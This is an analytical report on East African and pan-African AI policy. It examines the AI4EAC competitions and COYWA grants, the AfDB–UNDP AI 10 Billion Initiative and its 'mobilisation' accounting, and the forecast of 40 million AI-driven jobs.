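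The decision on "AI certification benchmarks for Kiswahili" is ambiguous. It could mean standards for testing people's AI skills in Kiswahili, which they would need to get a qualification without relying on English. It could also mean standards for testing how well AI systems handle the language, which governments would need when buying, for example, a chatbot for a Tanzanian clinic. The East African Kiswahili Commission would be an obvious choice to lead work on either.

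The teacher-education documents are a curriculum framework, an AI policy for colleges and a code of conduct. IUCEA and the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body for distance education, produced them together, separately from the German project. Specialists drafted them in Entebbe, Uganda, from 23 to 27 February, before the declaration existed. The drafters came from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, the four EAC members that IUCEA counted as Commonwealth countries. According to Commonwealth of Learning and IUCEA's *Concept Note and Agenda* (2025), the partners planned a three-hour online workshop on 28 April 2026 to validate the drafts for the whole EAC. This plan left the other four countries little time to influence documents that their teacher colleges are now supposed to use.

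Many schools where these teachers will work lack reliable electricity, devices and internet access. Participants at the August conference agreed that education technology should include radio, print and offline materials as well as AI. Teachers in these schools may benefit more from lessons on how AI makes mistakes than from practice with AI programs their schools cannot run.

### The AI4EAC competitions

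AI4EAC is a free programme of online courses, webinars and in-person training that ends in a competition. Zindi, a company that hosts data science contests, ran the first edition for the alliance. The organisers give entrants a dataset and a question, such as whether a photograph shows a bean plant in flower. Entrants train a model and upload its predictions, and Zindi scores them against answers the entrants cannot see. The first edition lasted about six months and finished on 28–29 March 2026, with $30,000 in prizes.

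Zindi's *AI4EAC Innovation Challenge* advertised for 2,000 students from 50 universities. The organisers later reported more than 3,800 students from 110 universities, but when they launched the second edition, they gave the first edition's figures as 3,891 participants from 57 universities, according to EAC-Germany's *EAC and Germany Launch 2nd Artificial Intelligence Innovation Challenge* (2026). The participant counts are close, but the university count fell by almost half, so the organisers probably changed how they counted universities, perhaps by merging campuses or removing duplicate names. The lower university figure is safer to use, and it still exceeds the target of 50.

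Sibomana and colleagues report 3,852 registrations and 986 participants in the final weekend, or about one in four. Some of those 986 may not have entered anything. The weekend had four contests. In Zindi's *AI4EAC Climate & Health Risk Prediction Challenge* (2026), 298 people joined and 136 were active, which presumably means that they submitted at least one set of predictions. In Zindi's *AI4EAC Skills2Job Intelligent Career Pathways Challenge* (2026), 206 joined and 99 were active. Across these two contests, 47 per cent of those who joined were active. If the other two contests were similar, around 460 people competed in the final, or 12 per cent of those who registered.

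That is a reasonable result for a free course, since many people sign up out of curiosity and some of those who left early may have learned what they wanted. But saying that the course "trained 3,800 students" would overstate the result. Sibomana and colleagues also count 5,126 submissions, but the number of inventions is smaller because an entrant can upload many versions of the same solution.

A contest score is better evidence of skill than a registration because it depends on predictions that work on unseen data, but it does not show that the programme taught the skill. Judging by the winners, previous education seems to have mattered a lot. Carnegie Mellon University Africa, the Kigali campus of an American university, took five of the twelve top-three places, Kenyan universities took another five, and universities in Kinshasa and Dodoma took the other two. To measure learning, the organisers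 would have to give entrants the same kind of test at the start and end of the programme.

The second edition opened in Arusha in August 2026. Its organisers hope to train 20,000 people, including researchers and entrepreneurs as well as students, and offer $50,000 in prizes. At the first edition's rates, 20,000 registrations would produce about 5,000 finalists and 2,400 active competitors. Equity Group Holdings, a Kenyan banking group, and Germany's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have joined as partners.

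One new contest is for models that could help detect and respond to Ebola. The Citizen's *East Africa turns to AI and youth innovators* (2026) reported at the time that cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda were approaching 5,000, with more than 2,000 deaths. EAC-Germany presents the prize money and the 20,000 places as belonging to the whole programme, although the newspaper's description could suggest that they were all for the Ebola contest. A good student model would help patients only if a health ministry tested it and supplied it with current data.

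### The start-up grants

EASTECO awarded the sixteen COYWA grants of $10,000 jointly with the African Union's development agency. News reports mention the grants alongside the declaration's AI plans, and Agaba mentions them directly before the AI4EAC prizes. Sibomana and colleagues list AI4EAC's participation figures under the COYWA awards, which wrongly suggests that 3,852 people competed for the grants.

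Very few of the grants went to AI companies, so the $160,000 should not count as investment in AI. The proceedings include a table of the sixteen winners with a column for their use of AI, and the entry for thirteen of them is "Not explicit". Those thirteen make such things as fruit juice, quick-cooking beans and biodegradable packaging. Of the other three, a company that breeds insects to turn waste into fertiliser is listed as "Bioconversion (not AI)", a Somali solar company has monitoring systems labelled "AI-lite", and a Ugandan recycling business uses AI to grade materials.

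Each Partner State had exactly two winners, which avoids the argument over national shares that the regional fund will face. An equal split works for $10,000 awards to small companies in any industry, but a fund would have a harder time finding two promising AI companies in each country every year.

### Evidence on jobs

None of the published accounts includes the number of AI4EAC participants who found work. EAC-Germany says that top performers got internships with leading organisations, but does not say how many or name the employers. Zindi, which reminded entrants in April to download their certificates, could easily publish how many people earned one, which would at least provide a completion figure.

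The alliance's predecessor, the dSkills@EA project, ran from 2021 to 2025, also with German funding, and trained more than 4,000 young people. GIZ's *Digital Skills for an Innovative East African Industry (dSkills@EA)* (2021) attributed high unemployment partly to the region's low productivity and said that universities were not serving private companies' needs. The project aimed to strengthen skills related to employment and innovation. Later accounts from IUCEA and EAC-Germany give the number trained, along with 300 private partners and 100 universities, but no employment results. Many of the trainees finished long enough ago that the project should have better data by now on whether they found jobs.

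GIZ could survey a sample of participants and compare their work and pay with those of similar applicants who did not get a place. A high employment rate alone would be weak evidence that the training helped, since ambitious students who volunteer for extra courses are more likely to find work anyway. The survey would cost a small part of €5 million and would be more useful than another participation count before the organisers expand to 20,000 people.

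### Keeping trained people in the region

Ministers also worry that the people they train will leave. In the declaration's twelfth resolution, they promise incentives, changes to government purchasing and new finance to "retain AI talent and scale locally developed solutions". The resolution does not specify the incentives or set a target for how many people should stay.

Some of the training could make it easier for graduates to leave their home countries. A certificate that foreign employers recognise is valuable to a graduate in Bujumbura partly because it can get her a job in Nairobi or Berlin. Adolf Mkenda, Tanzania's education minister, told the Kigali conference that his country identifies talented students early and sends them to leading universities abroad on scholarships. The government expects them to return and work on innovation at home, and some will, but the scholarships do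 not create jobs for them there.

In October, the ministers called for faster progress on letting engineers, architects, accountants and vets work across the EAC, an approach that could make it harder for some countries to retain talent. Data scientists are not on that list, but extending the approach to them would let them move to the region's best jobs. This could keep skilled people in East Africa while drawing them away from Burundi or South Sudan. "Retention" therefore needs a definition, because Kenya could meet a regional target at its neighbours' expense. A graduate can also stay in Kigali and work online for a company in California, which brings in income but does little for local products.

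Government purchasing may be the most promising of the three measures. Panellists in Kigali recommended that governments pay suppliers for measurable results, which would give small local companies a better chance against large established ones. A three-year contract from a health ministry would also let a company employ graduates for longer than a competition prize of a few thousand dollars would.

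### What happens when German money ends

Training has moved faster than the regional fund or shared data centres mainly because of German funding. GIZ had a budget, so it did not have to wait for eight finance ministries to pay. It also had two EAC institutions willing to coordinate the work and a contractor with a fixed end date.

The same arrangement makes the work fragile, because the Axum contract ends in December 2027. GIZ mentions possible co-financing from others but names no amount. IUCEA could not easily fund a €5 million project from its own budget, even over several years. Equity Group and the Japanese development agency JICA, which supported the first competition, might pay for more of the work, but neither has announced an amount.

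Germany has renewed its support before. When dSkills@EA ended, it financed the alliance, which has many of the same partners and aims. That precedent is reassuring for the next few years, but it also means that four years of German support did not produce a programme that East African governments could pay for themselves. GIZ seems aware of the problem, because it has asked the contractor to help design a permanent secretariat and governance model.

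Some parts would survive a funding cut better than others. The undergraduate module and the teacher-education documents already exist, and universities employ the lecturers who would use them. The network could continue on a small scale if the nodes let their staff spend time on it. The competitions would probably stop without outside money for prizes and Zindi. If the Partner States want to take over any of the coordination in January 2028, they will have to include it in the EAC's 2027/28 budget, which takes effect in July 2027.

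## The AI 10 Billion Initiative and what "mobilise" means

The AI 10 Billion Initiative is mainly a plan to get others to fund African AI projects. The African Development Bank and UNDP have not set aside $10 billion for it, and by early December 2026 they had not publicly named any loan, project or private investor as part of it. Reaching $10 billion by 2035 depends largely on governments, lenders and companies that have yet to join.

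### How the initiative should work

The Bank built the initiative around five "enablers" that it thinks countries need to benefit from AI: data, compute, skills, trust and capital. It took them from its 2025 report on AI and productivity. A service that gives farmers spoken advice in their own languages, one of the uses that UNDP (2026) lists, would need all five. Its developer would need recordings of each language, chips to train and run the model, and staff to maintain it. Farmers would have to trust the advice and believe that nobody would misuse what they say about their land. Somebody would also have to fund the service before it earned anything.

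In February, the partners described the spending slightly differently. The Bank's release, republished by eTrade for all, covers start-ups, regional data infrastructure, policy and skills, but its sentence on how the money would reach companies is garbled. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) explains more clearly that the money would support companies from an early trial through to loans and share sales. UNDP also lists "regional data embassies", which are data centres where a country stores its data on another country's territory but keeps it under its own law.

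By October, the partners had a three-step plan for each country. They would study where AI could raise productivity, develop public and private projects to the point where financiers would consider them, and then bring governments, investors and regional organisations together to fund them. They intend to start with five countries, which they have not named, and reach twenty by the end of 2027.

The Bank offers research, financing and its relationships with 54 African member governments. UNDP offers its country offices and the technical staff of its AI Hub for Sustainable Development. Neither has attached a sum to its role. According to their October release, the capital that AI needs already exists and only lacks "a shared focus". Investors do have money, but focus is not the only obstacle, because they also have safer places to put it. How much of it arrives will probably depend on the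 work of preparing good projects. A start-up in Kampala cannot yet apply to the initiative for money, because the partners have described a way of arranging finance, not a fund with its own application rules.

### Pledged, committed, disbursed and mobilised

A pledge is a public promise to provide money. A commitment is a firm written obligation "backed by the necessary funds", according to the *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that sets the standards for aid statistics. Disbursement is the actual payment. A bank might pledge $20 million in January, commit it in June by signing a loan agreement, and disburse it over the next three years as the borrower builds.

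A public body mobilises money when it causes a private investor to invest, for example by offering a guarantee. The OECD requires "a demonstrable causal link" between the public action and the investment, so a public body should not count an investor who would have invested anyway. Agencies usually count money as mobilised when the investor signs, so the investor may not have paid it yet.

"Seeks to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035" is weaker than any of these. "Seeks" means that the partners will try, and "up to" makes the figure a ceiling. The OECD advises donors to pledge only amounts over which they have "an appropriate degree of control and authority", a standard the $10 billion does not meet because neither the Bank nor UNDP controls private investors. UNDP said in February that the initiative "anticipates mobilizing phased commitments", which are commitments UNDP hopes others will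 make later.

In the October texts, the partners added another verb, speaking in English of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year over the next decade. *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative* (2026), the Bank's French text on allAfrica, uses "en mobilisant" (by mobilising). The difference may be only a translator's choice, but "orchestrate" has no standard meaning in aid statistics, and a partner could use it for almost any money it had helped arrange.

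### Who could claim an $80 million project

In a hypothetical project, the Bank lends $20 million to a new data centre and others provide $60 million: commercial banks lend $25 million, private investors buy $20 million in shares, and the national government pays $15 million. UNDP's staff prepared the project, but UNDP put no money into it. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Party | Own money | What it might claim to have mobilised |
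|---|---|---|
| African Development Bank | 20 | 45 (private money) or 60 (everyone else's) |
| National government | 15 | 65 |
| UNDP | 0 | 80 |
| Commercial banks | 25 | – |
| Private investors | 20 | – |

If the Bank, the government and UNDP each use their largest figure, they can report a total of $205 million from a project that cost $80 million, without any of them inventing a number. UNDP could fairly argue that nobody would have financed the project without its preparation, and the Bank could say the same of its loan. But adding the claims together would count some of the money more than once. A single set of accounts would divide the credit for the $45 million of private money among the public bodies.

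Development banks have had a joint method for measuring private mobilisation since 2016. According to Donor Tracker, it divides mobilisation into direct and indirect. In the example, the commercial banks' $25 million would be direct if the African Development Bank had recruited them. The investors' $20 million would be indirect if they had invested alongside the Bank without its active help. Indirect mobilisation is harder to credit to the Bank, because the investors may have planned the data centre before approaching the Bank.

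The Bank could also announce "$80 million in financing", which would be true of the project but four times what the Bank had lent. The Asian Development Bank, a separate institution, reported its 2025 results in a similar way. It committed $29.3 billion of its own and mobilised $14.7 billion from partners, for a total of $44 billion, according to its *ADB scaled up operations to $29.3 Billion in 2025* (2026). That is fair as long as both figures are visible, but someone who saw only the total would think the bank had committed 50% more than it did.

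Even global totals for mobilised private finance vary by source. IFC's *Mobilization of Private Finance by Multilateral Development Banks and Development Finance Institutions* (2026) puts the amount mobilised in low- and middle-income countries in 2024 at $108.7 billion, while OECD's *Private Finance Mobilisation Report 2026* (2026) puts it at $77 billion. The reports cover different institutions and use different rules for assigning credit.

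The releases on the AI 10 Billion Initiative do not explain which money will count toward the target. If all $80 million in the invented project counted, the partners could reach $10 billion with 125 such projects and $2.5 billion in Bank loans. If only private money counted, they would need 222 projects and about $4.4 billion in loans. The example is also optimistic, since it assumes that each dollar from the Bank attracts $2.25 of private money, while Attridge and Engen estimated about 75 cents for the developing world. At that rate, a total of $10 billion would have to include about $5.7 billion from development banks and similar institutions.

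### Progress since February

After the launch, the Bank planned a ten-month roadshow to find partners, which should be ending about now. From 5 to 7 October, a UNDP delegation visited the Bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move the initiative "from launch to delivery". The release about the visit contains the three steps and the plan for twenty countries. It also gives the number of jobs as 25 million, down from 40 million in the Bank's February release, without explaining the change.

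Neither the English nor the French release reports a board approval, a named private partner, a first project or a governing body. News and web searches for the initiative's name found no board approval either, but the Bank could have approved a relevant loan under another name, and its project database would be the place to find it. Both releases refer readers to a separate brief for details of the programme, and any governance rules would most likely appear there.

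At the Nairobi forum, the Harmonic Innovation Group, an Italian company, announced an initial €50 million for African start-ups. UNDP's press release lists this programme separately from the AI 10 Billion Initiative. The company is easy to mistake for a private partner funding the initiative because the release prints a quotation from its chief executive directly below the item on the initiative, but he was talking about the company's own programme. The €50 million should not count towards the $10 billion unless the initiative's partners say that it does.

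The Bank and UNDP have also done related work. In June, UNDP (2026) launched an accelerator for digital public infrastructure, the shared systems governments use for functions such as identity and payments. In September, the two joined Google and Apolitical, a learning platform for civil servants, in offering officials free AI training, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026). The Bank also signed a three-year letter of intent on AI with a South Korean government agency, according to Whitehead's *AfDB Signs Three-Year AI Letter of Intent With Korea's NIA* (2026). This work may help the initiative later, but the letter of intent does not commit any money and the training does not finance any projects.

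In November, Akinwumi Adesina, the Bank's former president, proposed a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). His proposal is separate from the initiative. Later that month, the Bank warned that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the global boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

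### Is $1 billion a year realistic?

The Bank approved more than $11 billion in financing in 2025 and disbursed a record $7.1 billion (African Development Bank, 2026). The gap is normal because borrowers draw on loans over several years. Supplying $1 billion a year for AI alone would take about 9 per cent of the Bank's 2025 approvals, a large share for a single technology when it also pays for roads, farms and power lines.

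Its digital lending has been much smaller. The African Development Bank's *Over 66 Million Africans Gain Digital Access* (2025) reports $2.9 billion over a decade, or about $290 million a year, mostly for networks, skills, policy and technology companies. The initiative's annual target is more than three times that, but the Bank expects others to provide much of the money. If it supplied a quarter, as in the invented project, its share would be $250 million a year, slightly less than it already spends on all its digital work.

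This makes the target look achievable, but it also makes it easier to relabel existing work. A fibre-optic cable helps people use AI, so the Bank could count its ordinary broadband loans towards the $10 billion and be more than a quarter of the way there without any new money. The partners could guard against this by publishing a list of projects and marking which ones they would have financed anyway.

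Solomon Quaynor, the African Development Bank's vice-president for the private sector, says in the Bank's *Impact Beyond the Numbers* (2026) that "mobilization is going to be key" and that the Bank does not need to deliver the highest volume of lending by itself. Its private sector operations reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The OECD found that Africa received 30 per cent of the private finance mobilised from 2021 to 2024, which would be about $23 billion at the 2024 level. But by IFC's figures, all low-income countries together received only $6.6 billion in 2024, so the partners will find the target easier to reach if they concentrate on richer countries.

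### The AI Hub and the Bologna agreements

UNDP does most of its related work through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome, which it runs with Italy's industry ministry. G7 leaders endorsed the Hub in 2024. It opened in June 2025 with 25 partnerships, according to UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025). The Hub connects African developers with computers, advice and European companies. The African Development Bank is a member.

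A report launched with the Hub put Africa's investment gap in compute alone at $30 billion. Even if the AI 10 Billion Initiative spent everything on compute and nothing on the other four enablers, it would cover only a third of that gap.

The Hub's most tangible result so far is access to computing power. By June 2026, its first group of 130 start-ups had used Italy's Leonardo supercomputer and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the 1.5 million GPU hours that the organisers promised in Nairobi would be worth $3 million, which is useful to a small company but is 0.03 per cent of $10 billion.

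The same release announced seven partnerships that companies and research institutions had signed at an event in Bologna that month:

- DeepLeaf, which makes software that detects crop diseases, will have an Italian agricultural institute, Fondazione Edmund Mach, test its models.
- IRIS Africa signed three agreements: with the Africa Compute Fund on infrastructure, with Chestify AI Labs on chest X-rays, and with Crane AI Labs on local languages.
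- Twist, a company in an Italian investment group's portfolio, made parallel agreements with Crane and the Africa Compute Fund. It "expressed interest" in supplying refurbished phones and laptops for voice AI that works offline.
- Apodissi/Afrigene and Armstrong EdTech will work together on multilingual education.

Some of these agreements could matter in East Africa. Crane has already processed Luganda, a major Ugandan language, on Leonardo, and Chestify's software has screened nearly 50,000 patients. But UNDP gives no sum for any of the seven, and Twist has expressed interest in supplying devices without pledging to do so. A separate statement of intent on energy-efficient computing, which involves Horus Labs Rwanda and Carnegie Mellon University Africa, has no published budget. UNDP does not present any of these agreements as part of the AI 10 Billion Initiative.

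### How it differs from the EAC's fund

| | AI 10 Billion Initiative | Regional AI Technologies Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | African Development Bank and UNDP, with private partners | The EAC's Partner States |
| Geography | Africa, starting with five countries | The eight EAC countries |
| Size | Target of up to $10 billion by 2035 | No published amount |
| Stage in December 2026 | Launched; partners preparing work in the first countries | Agreed in principle; no manager or budget |

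The initiative and the EAC's regional AI fund still have no formal link. The closest thing to one in the initiative's releases is a plan to invite "regional economic communities", which include the EAC, to the investment platforms. An invitation would let the EAC propose cross-border projects, but it would not give the regional fund a claim on the initiative's money.

The Bank can also work in East Africa without the fund. It has already backed the East Africa Broadband Network, which links Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to undersea cables. If it later finances an AI project in Kenya or Uganda, it will probably lend directly to the government or company in charge, and the project could count towards the $10 billion even if no money passes through the EAC.

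## The forecast of 40 million jobs

The 40 million jobs figure comes from a forecast for the whole African economy, made eight months before the AI 10 Billion Initiative began. The forecasters assumed that most of the continent would adopt AI and that governments, lenders and companies would pay for it. The initiative's partners later adopted 40 million, the top of the forecast's range, as their own target. $10 billion would create roughly one million jobs at the cost per job that economists have measured in job programmes elsewhere.

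### The source and its date

The forecast appears in the African Development Bank's *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* (2025). The consulting firm Bazara Tech carried out the study under a working group of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies. The report ends with an appeal to G20 governments to back its roadmap, so it is partly a case for investment.

The African Development Bank's report is dated June 2025, and the Bank's French release of October 2026, on allAfrica, also gives June as the month of publication. Some news reports date it to December instead. The Bank only publicised the report on 13 December, in the press release *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025), and Agaba seems to have mistaken the release's date for the report's. The press release gives the $1 trillion figure but no number of jobs.

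### How the forecasters reached $1 trillion

TheGBJournal's *Artificial Intelligence could generate up to US $1 trillion in additional GDP* (2025) describes a top-down method. The forecasters start from a baseline in which reforms continue gradually and investment stays near its current level. In that baseline, Africa's output reaches $4.23 trillion in 2035, in inflation-adjusted 2015 dollars. They then take an estimate that AI will add $25 trillion to the world economy by 2035 and give Africa 4 per cent of it. This $1 trillion raises Africa's output to $5.23 trillion, 24 per cent above the baseline.

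The 4 per cent is an assumption that the forecasters call a "fair share" and justify by supposing that Africa makes faster progress on the five enablers that the initiative later adopted. Africa now produces just under 3 per cent of world output, and a 3 per cent share of the gain would be $750 billion. In the report's low scenario, "Status Quo Drift", pilot projects multiply but never expand, and Africa gets 1 per cent, or $250 billion. Jain (2026), in *The State of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Africa*, writes that AI will add "at least" that much, but the low scenario is not a minimum.

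Africa's share of the gain can be larger than its share of the world economy only if AI helps Africa proportionally more than the world as a whole. Economists at the International Monetary Fund expect the opposite. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Cerutti and colleagues, models countries' industries, preparedness and access to technology, and finds that AI could boost growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries.

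The forecast also implies a sharp acceleration in growth. The Bank describes $1 trillion as nearly a third of Africa's current output, which puts that output at a little over $3 trillion. Over a decade, output would have to grow by about 3 per cent a year to reach the baseline and by more than 5 per cent a year to reach $5.23 trillion.

The forecasters assign 58 per cent of the gain to five sectors:

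| Sector | Share of the gain | Amount in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 20% | $200 billion |
| Wholesale and retail | 14% | $140 billion |
| Manufacturing | 9% | $90 billion |
| Finance | 8% | $80 billion |
| Health | 7% | $70 billion |

These amounts are exact percentages of $1 trillion, so they divide up the total and do not provide a separate check on it. The forecast also ranks agriculture first, perhaps because so many Africans work in it, but that order is debatable. UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, concluded in a paper on frontier technologies, including AI, that manufacturing and high-value services benefit the most.

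The report's figure for extra tax revenue, $150 billion a year, is 15 per cent of the $1 trillion in extra output. African governments typically collect close to that share of output in tax, so the forecasters probably applied a normal tax rate to the extra output. If the $1 trillion is wrong, the tax figure will be wrong in the same proportion.

### From output to jobs

The Bank's press releases do not explain how $1 trillion would translate into 35 to 40 million jobs. The report lists both figures as results for 2035, at the end of a chain that starts with the five enablers and includes intermediate steps such as cheaper computing and wider use of AI by small companies. A rough calculation can still test whether the two figures are consistent.

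ISS African Futures' *Work/Jobs* puts Africa's working-age population at 847 million in 2023. If it grows to 1.15 billion by 2035 and 650 million of those people work, 40 million more jobs would raise employment by about 6 per cent, while output rises by 24 per cent. Employment would therefore rise by about 0.25 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra output.

That ratio is modest. In an earlier *African Economic Outlook*, the Bank estimated that employment grew by 0.41 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in output between 2000 and 2014. At that rate, $1 trillion would bring more than 60 million jobs. The $1 trillion estimate is therefore a weaker part of the forecast than the step from output to jobs. If jobs shrink in proportion to output, the low scenario would bring about 10 million.

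Based on the same figures, most of the gain would probably go to people who would be working anyway. In the baseline, 650 million workers produce an average of about $6,500 each. Forty million extra workers at that average would add $260 billion, about a quarter of the $1 trillion gain. The rest would have to come from higher productivity in existing jobs or from new jobs that are far more productive than average.

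### The roadmap to 2035

The report divides the work into three phases: ignition (2025–27), consolidation (2028–31) and scale (2032–35). The Bank considers the first phase critical. Ousmane Fall, its director of industrial and trade development, said that reaching early milestones by 2026 would "set Africa's AI flywheel in motion". The report uses "flywheel" to describe the five enablers, each of which is supposed to make the others more useful.

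If the extra growth starts two years late and then continues at the same pace, the gain in 2035 is still about $780 billion, compared with $1 trillion without the delay. The loss might be smaller, because the roadmap leaves the widest adoption until the last phase. The Bank's argument against leaving countries out is stronger than its argument against delay. According to the report, the gain shrinks if only eight or ten countries become ready, because shared infrastructure goes underused.

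The report lists what each group should deliver by December 2026:

- The African Union and regional organisations such as the EAC should publish scorecards on the five enablers and start building two "data embassies" with GPUs.
- Development banks and donors should secure the first $4 billion for an Africa AI Growth & Innovation Fund, with guarantees covering the first 20 per cent of losses.
- Companies should help provide vouchers for compute, with a stretch target of about 50 million GPU hours.
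- Universities should certify 5,000 machine-learning engineers.

The initiative's October release, published by UNDP, reports none of these as complete. The organisers promised 1.5 million GPU hours in Nairobi, which is 3 per cent of the voucher target, and the initiative has not yet named an investor. The ignition phase runs for another year, but its early milestones are probably late.

### What counts as a job

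The report forecasts "35–40 million net new digital and digitally enabled jobs". "Net" means after subtracting the jobs lost to AI, but the published figures do not include an estimate of those losses. They also do not distinguish full-time from part-time work. "Digital" presumably covers work such as programming, and "digitally enabled" could cover almost anyone whose work depends on a phone or computer.

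These definitions can change a total by a factor of ten. Suppose a delivery app in Kampala signs up 10,000 motorcycle riders, of whom 7,000 were already carrying parcels. Another 1,000 riders who don't use the app lose their customers and quit. The new riders work half a normal week on average.

| What the company counts | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Jobs the app supports | 10,000 |
| New jobs, gross | 3,000 |
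| New jobs, net of those lost | 2,000 |
| Net new jobs, as full-time equivalents | 1,000 |

The company could truthfully publish any of these numbers. Only the last two are close to what most people mean by "net new jobs", and they are the hardest to measure because doing so requires finding the riders who gave up.

Net job creation is an awkward measure in poor countries because few people there can afford to be unemployed. A typist who loses her job may sell phone credit or help on a relative's farm, and she will still count as employed in labour statistics. Total employment therefore depends largely on the number of adults. AI could raise incomes a lot, or push people into worse jobs, while barely changing the number of people at work. Earnings and hours would be more informative than a count of jobs.

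### How a forecast became a target

The wording changed as the number moved from the report to the press and then to the initiative.

| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The Bank's report, June 2025 | "35–40 million net new digital and digitally enabled jobs" | – |
| BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper | 35–40 million "new digital jobs" | No "net" or "digitally enabled" |
| The Bank's launch release, February 2026 | "unlock up to 40 million new jobs" | No range and no "digital"; now a programme's aim |
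| The Nairobi forum's post-event report | "up to 45 million jobs" | Above the forecast's range |
| October 2026 release | "can contribute to 25 million jobs" | Lower number, weaker verb |

Folake Balogun, who covered the report for BusinessDay, still presented the jobs as possible if Africa fully embraced AI. In February, this forecast of what AI might do across 54 countries became the planned result of one programme. In the release republished by eTrade for all, the Bank wrote that the initiative's resources "will be deployed to unlock" the jobs, and a line above the text gave the purpose as "to create 40 million jobs".

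The partners also left out the forecast's conditions. The forecast requires nearly the whole continent to become ready for AI, but the initiative aims to reach only twenty countries by the end of 2027. In October the partners worded the claim more carefully, writing that the initiative "can contribute to" the jobs along with others. But they lowered the number of jobs by more than a third and kept the $1 trillion, so they either expect fewer jobs from the same growth or are counting something different.

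At the launch, UNDP's Kenya office also cited 400 jobs that it and private companies had already created for people with disabilities, according to a press release from the Italian Embassy in Nairobi (2026). That is one job for every 100,000 in the forecast of 40 million. The office presented the 400 jobs as an example of what partnerships using AI could do on a larger scale, but the release does not establish that AI had any part in creating them.

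### What $250 a job means

Dividing $10 billion by 40 million jobs gives $250 a job. With the October target of 25 million, it is $400.

Programmes that set out to create jobs cost far more per job. The Nigerian government's business plan competition, YouWiN!, gave about 1,200 entrepreneurs grants averaging nearly $50,000. It chose some winners at random from the semi-finalists, so the economist David McKenzie could compare them with similar people who got nothing. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), he estimated that the competition had created about 7,000 jobs at roughly $8,500 each, a good result. His separate review of job training in developing countries put the typical cost at $17,000 to $60,000 for each additional person in work, because most trainees who found jobs would have found them anyway.

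At YouWiN!'s cost per job, $10 billion would create about 1.2 million jobs. At the training programmes' cost per job, it would create between 170,000 and 600,000. To match the forecast's $250 a job, each of EASTECO's $10,000 start-up grants would have to create 40 jobs, which is a lot for a small business such as a juice company.

This comparison would be unfair if the Bank expected most of the jobs to come from AI spreading through the economy, because the $10 billion would then be only a small part of the cost. One of the report's milestones is for private companies in its "Scale Accelerator" countries to invest at least 1 per cent of national output in AI. If companies across Africa did the same, they would invest more than $30 billion a year at current output, or over $300 billion in a decade. That is more than $7,500 for each of the 40 million jobs, much closer to YouWiN!'s result.

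On this reading, $250 a job is no longer implausible, but most of the jobs would not be due to the initiative. Its $10 billion would be about 3 per cent of the investment, and 3 per cent of 40 million jobs is 1.2 million. The close match with the YouWiN! estimate is partly luck, but both methods suggest about one million jobs.

The partners' money may well matter more in some projects than its size suggests. If farmers have phones, data and trained advisers but nobody will finance the last piece of a service, a small loan could make the rest productive. But whoever supplied the data or trained the advisers could claim the same jobs, just as several public bodies can claim to have mobilised the same investment. To take credit for a job, the partners would need to show that it would not have existed without them, for example by opening a service in some districts before others and comparing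 employment.

### The number of people who need work

The Wheeler Institute's *AI for Africa* forecasts that more than 20 million young Africans will enter the workforce each year until 2050, or over 200 million in ten years. Even 40 million jobs would employ only about one in five of them, and 25 million would employ one in eight.

Other counts give a different proportion. The Bank and UNDP use a figure of more than 300 million, but this counts everyone who will reach working age, including some who will stay in school or not look for work. A guest article on UNECA's website puts the need at 15 million new jobs a year, or 150 million over a decade. Forty million jobs would be more than a quarter of that total.

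theGBJournal lists "300 million youth integrated into workforce" among the benefits of AI, beside the 35 to 40 million jobs. But these young people will reach working age whatever happens with AI, and 40 million jobs cannot employ 300 million people. If AI is to help the others, it will have to raise what they earn from farming, trading and other work they would be doing anyway.

### Evidence from African workers and companies

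Most African workers do jobs that current AI can affect only a little. The International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025) estimated that 11 per cent of workers in low-income countries are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, compared with 34 per cent in high-income countries. Generative AI produces text, images and similar material, and an occupation is exposed if AI could do or help with a meaningful part of its tasks. In *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025), Demombynes, Langbein and Weber of the World Bank used surveys from 25 such countries and found high exposure for 12 per cent of workers in the low-income group, some of whom had no electricity.

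Low exposure to AI protects jobs, but it also limits the gains. Exposed workers tend to be educated and live in cities, so suppose they produce 30 per cent of a country's output. They would have to become 80 per cent more productive to raise total output by 24 per cent on their own. The forecast therefore depends on AI also helping people whose tasks it can't do, such as farmers who receive better rainfall predictions. The exposure studies do not measure this effect.

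Few careful trials of AI have involved African workers. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that research and policy debate on AI have focused on high-income countries. Two studies from Kenya are among the most useful.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no difference to average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 per cent, while struggling owners did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. If this holds more widely, AI could help strong companies hire while weak ones shrink, and the total number of jobs might hardly change.

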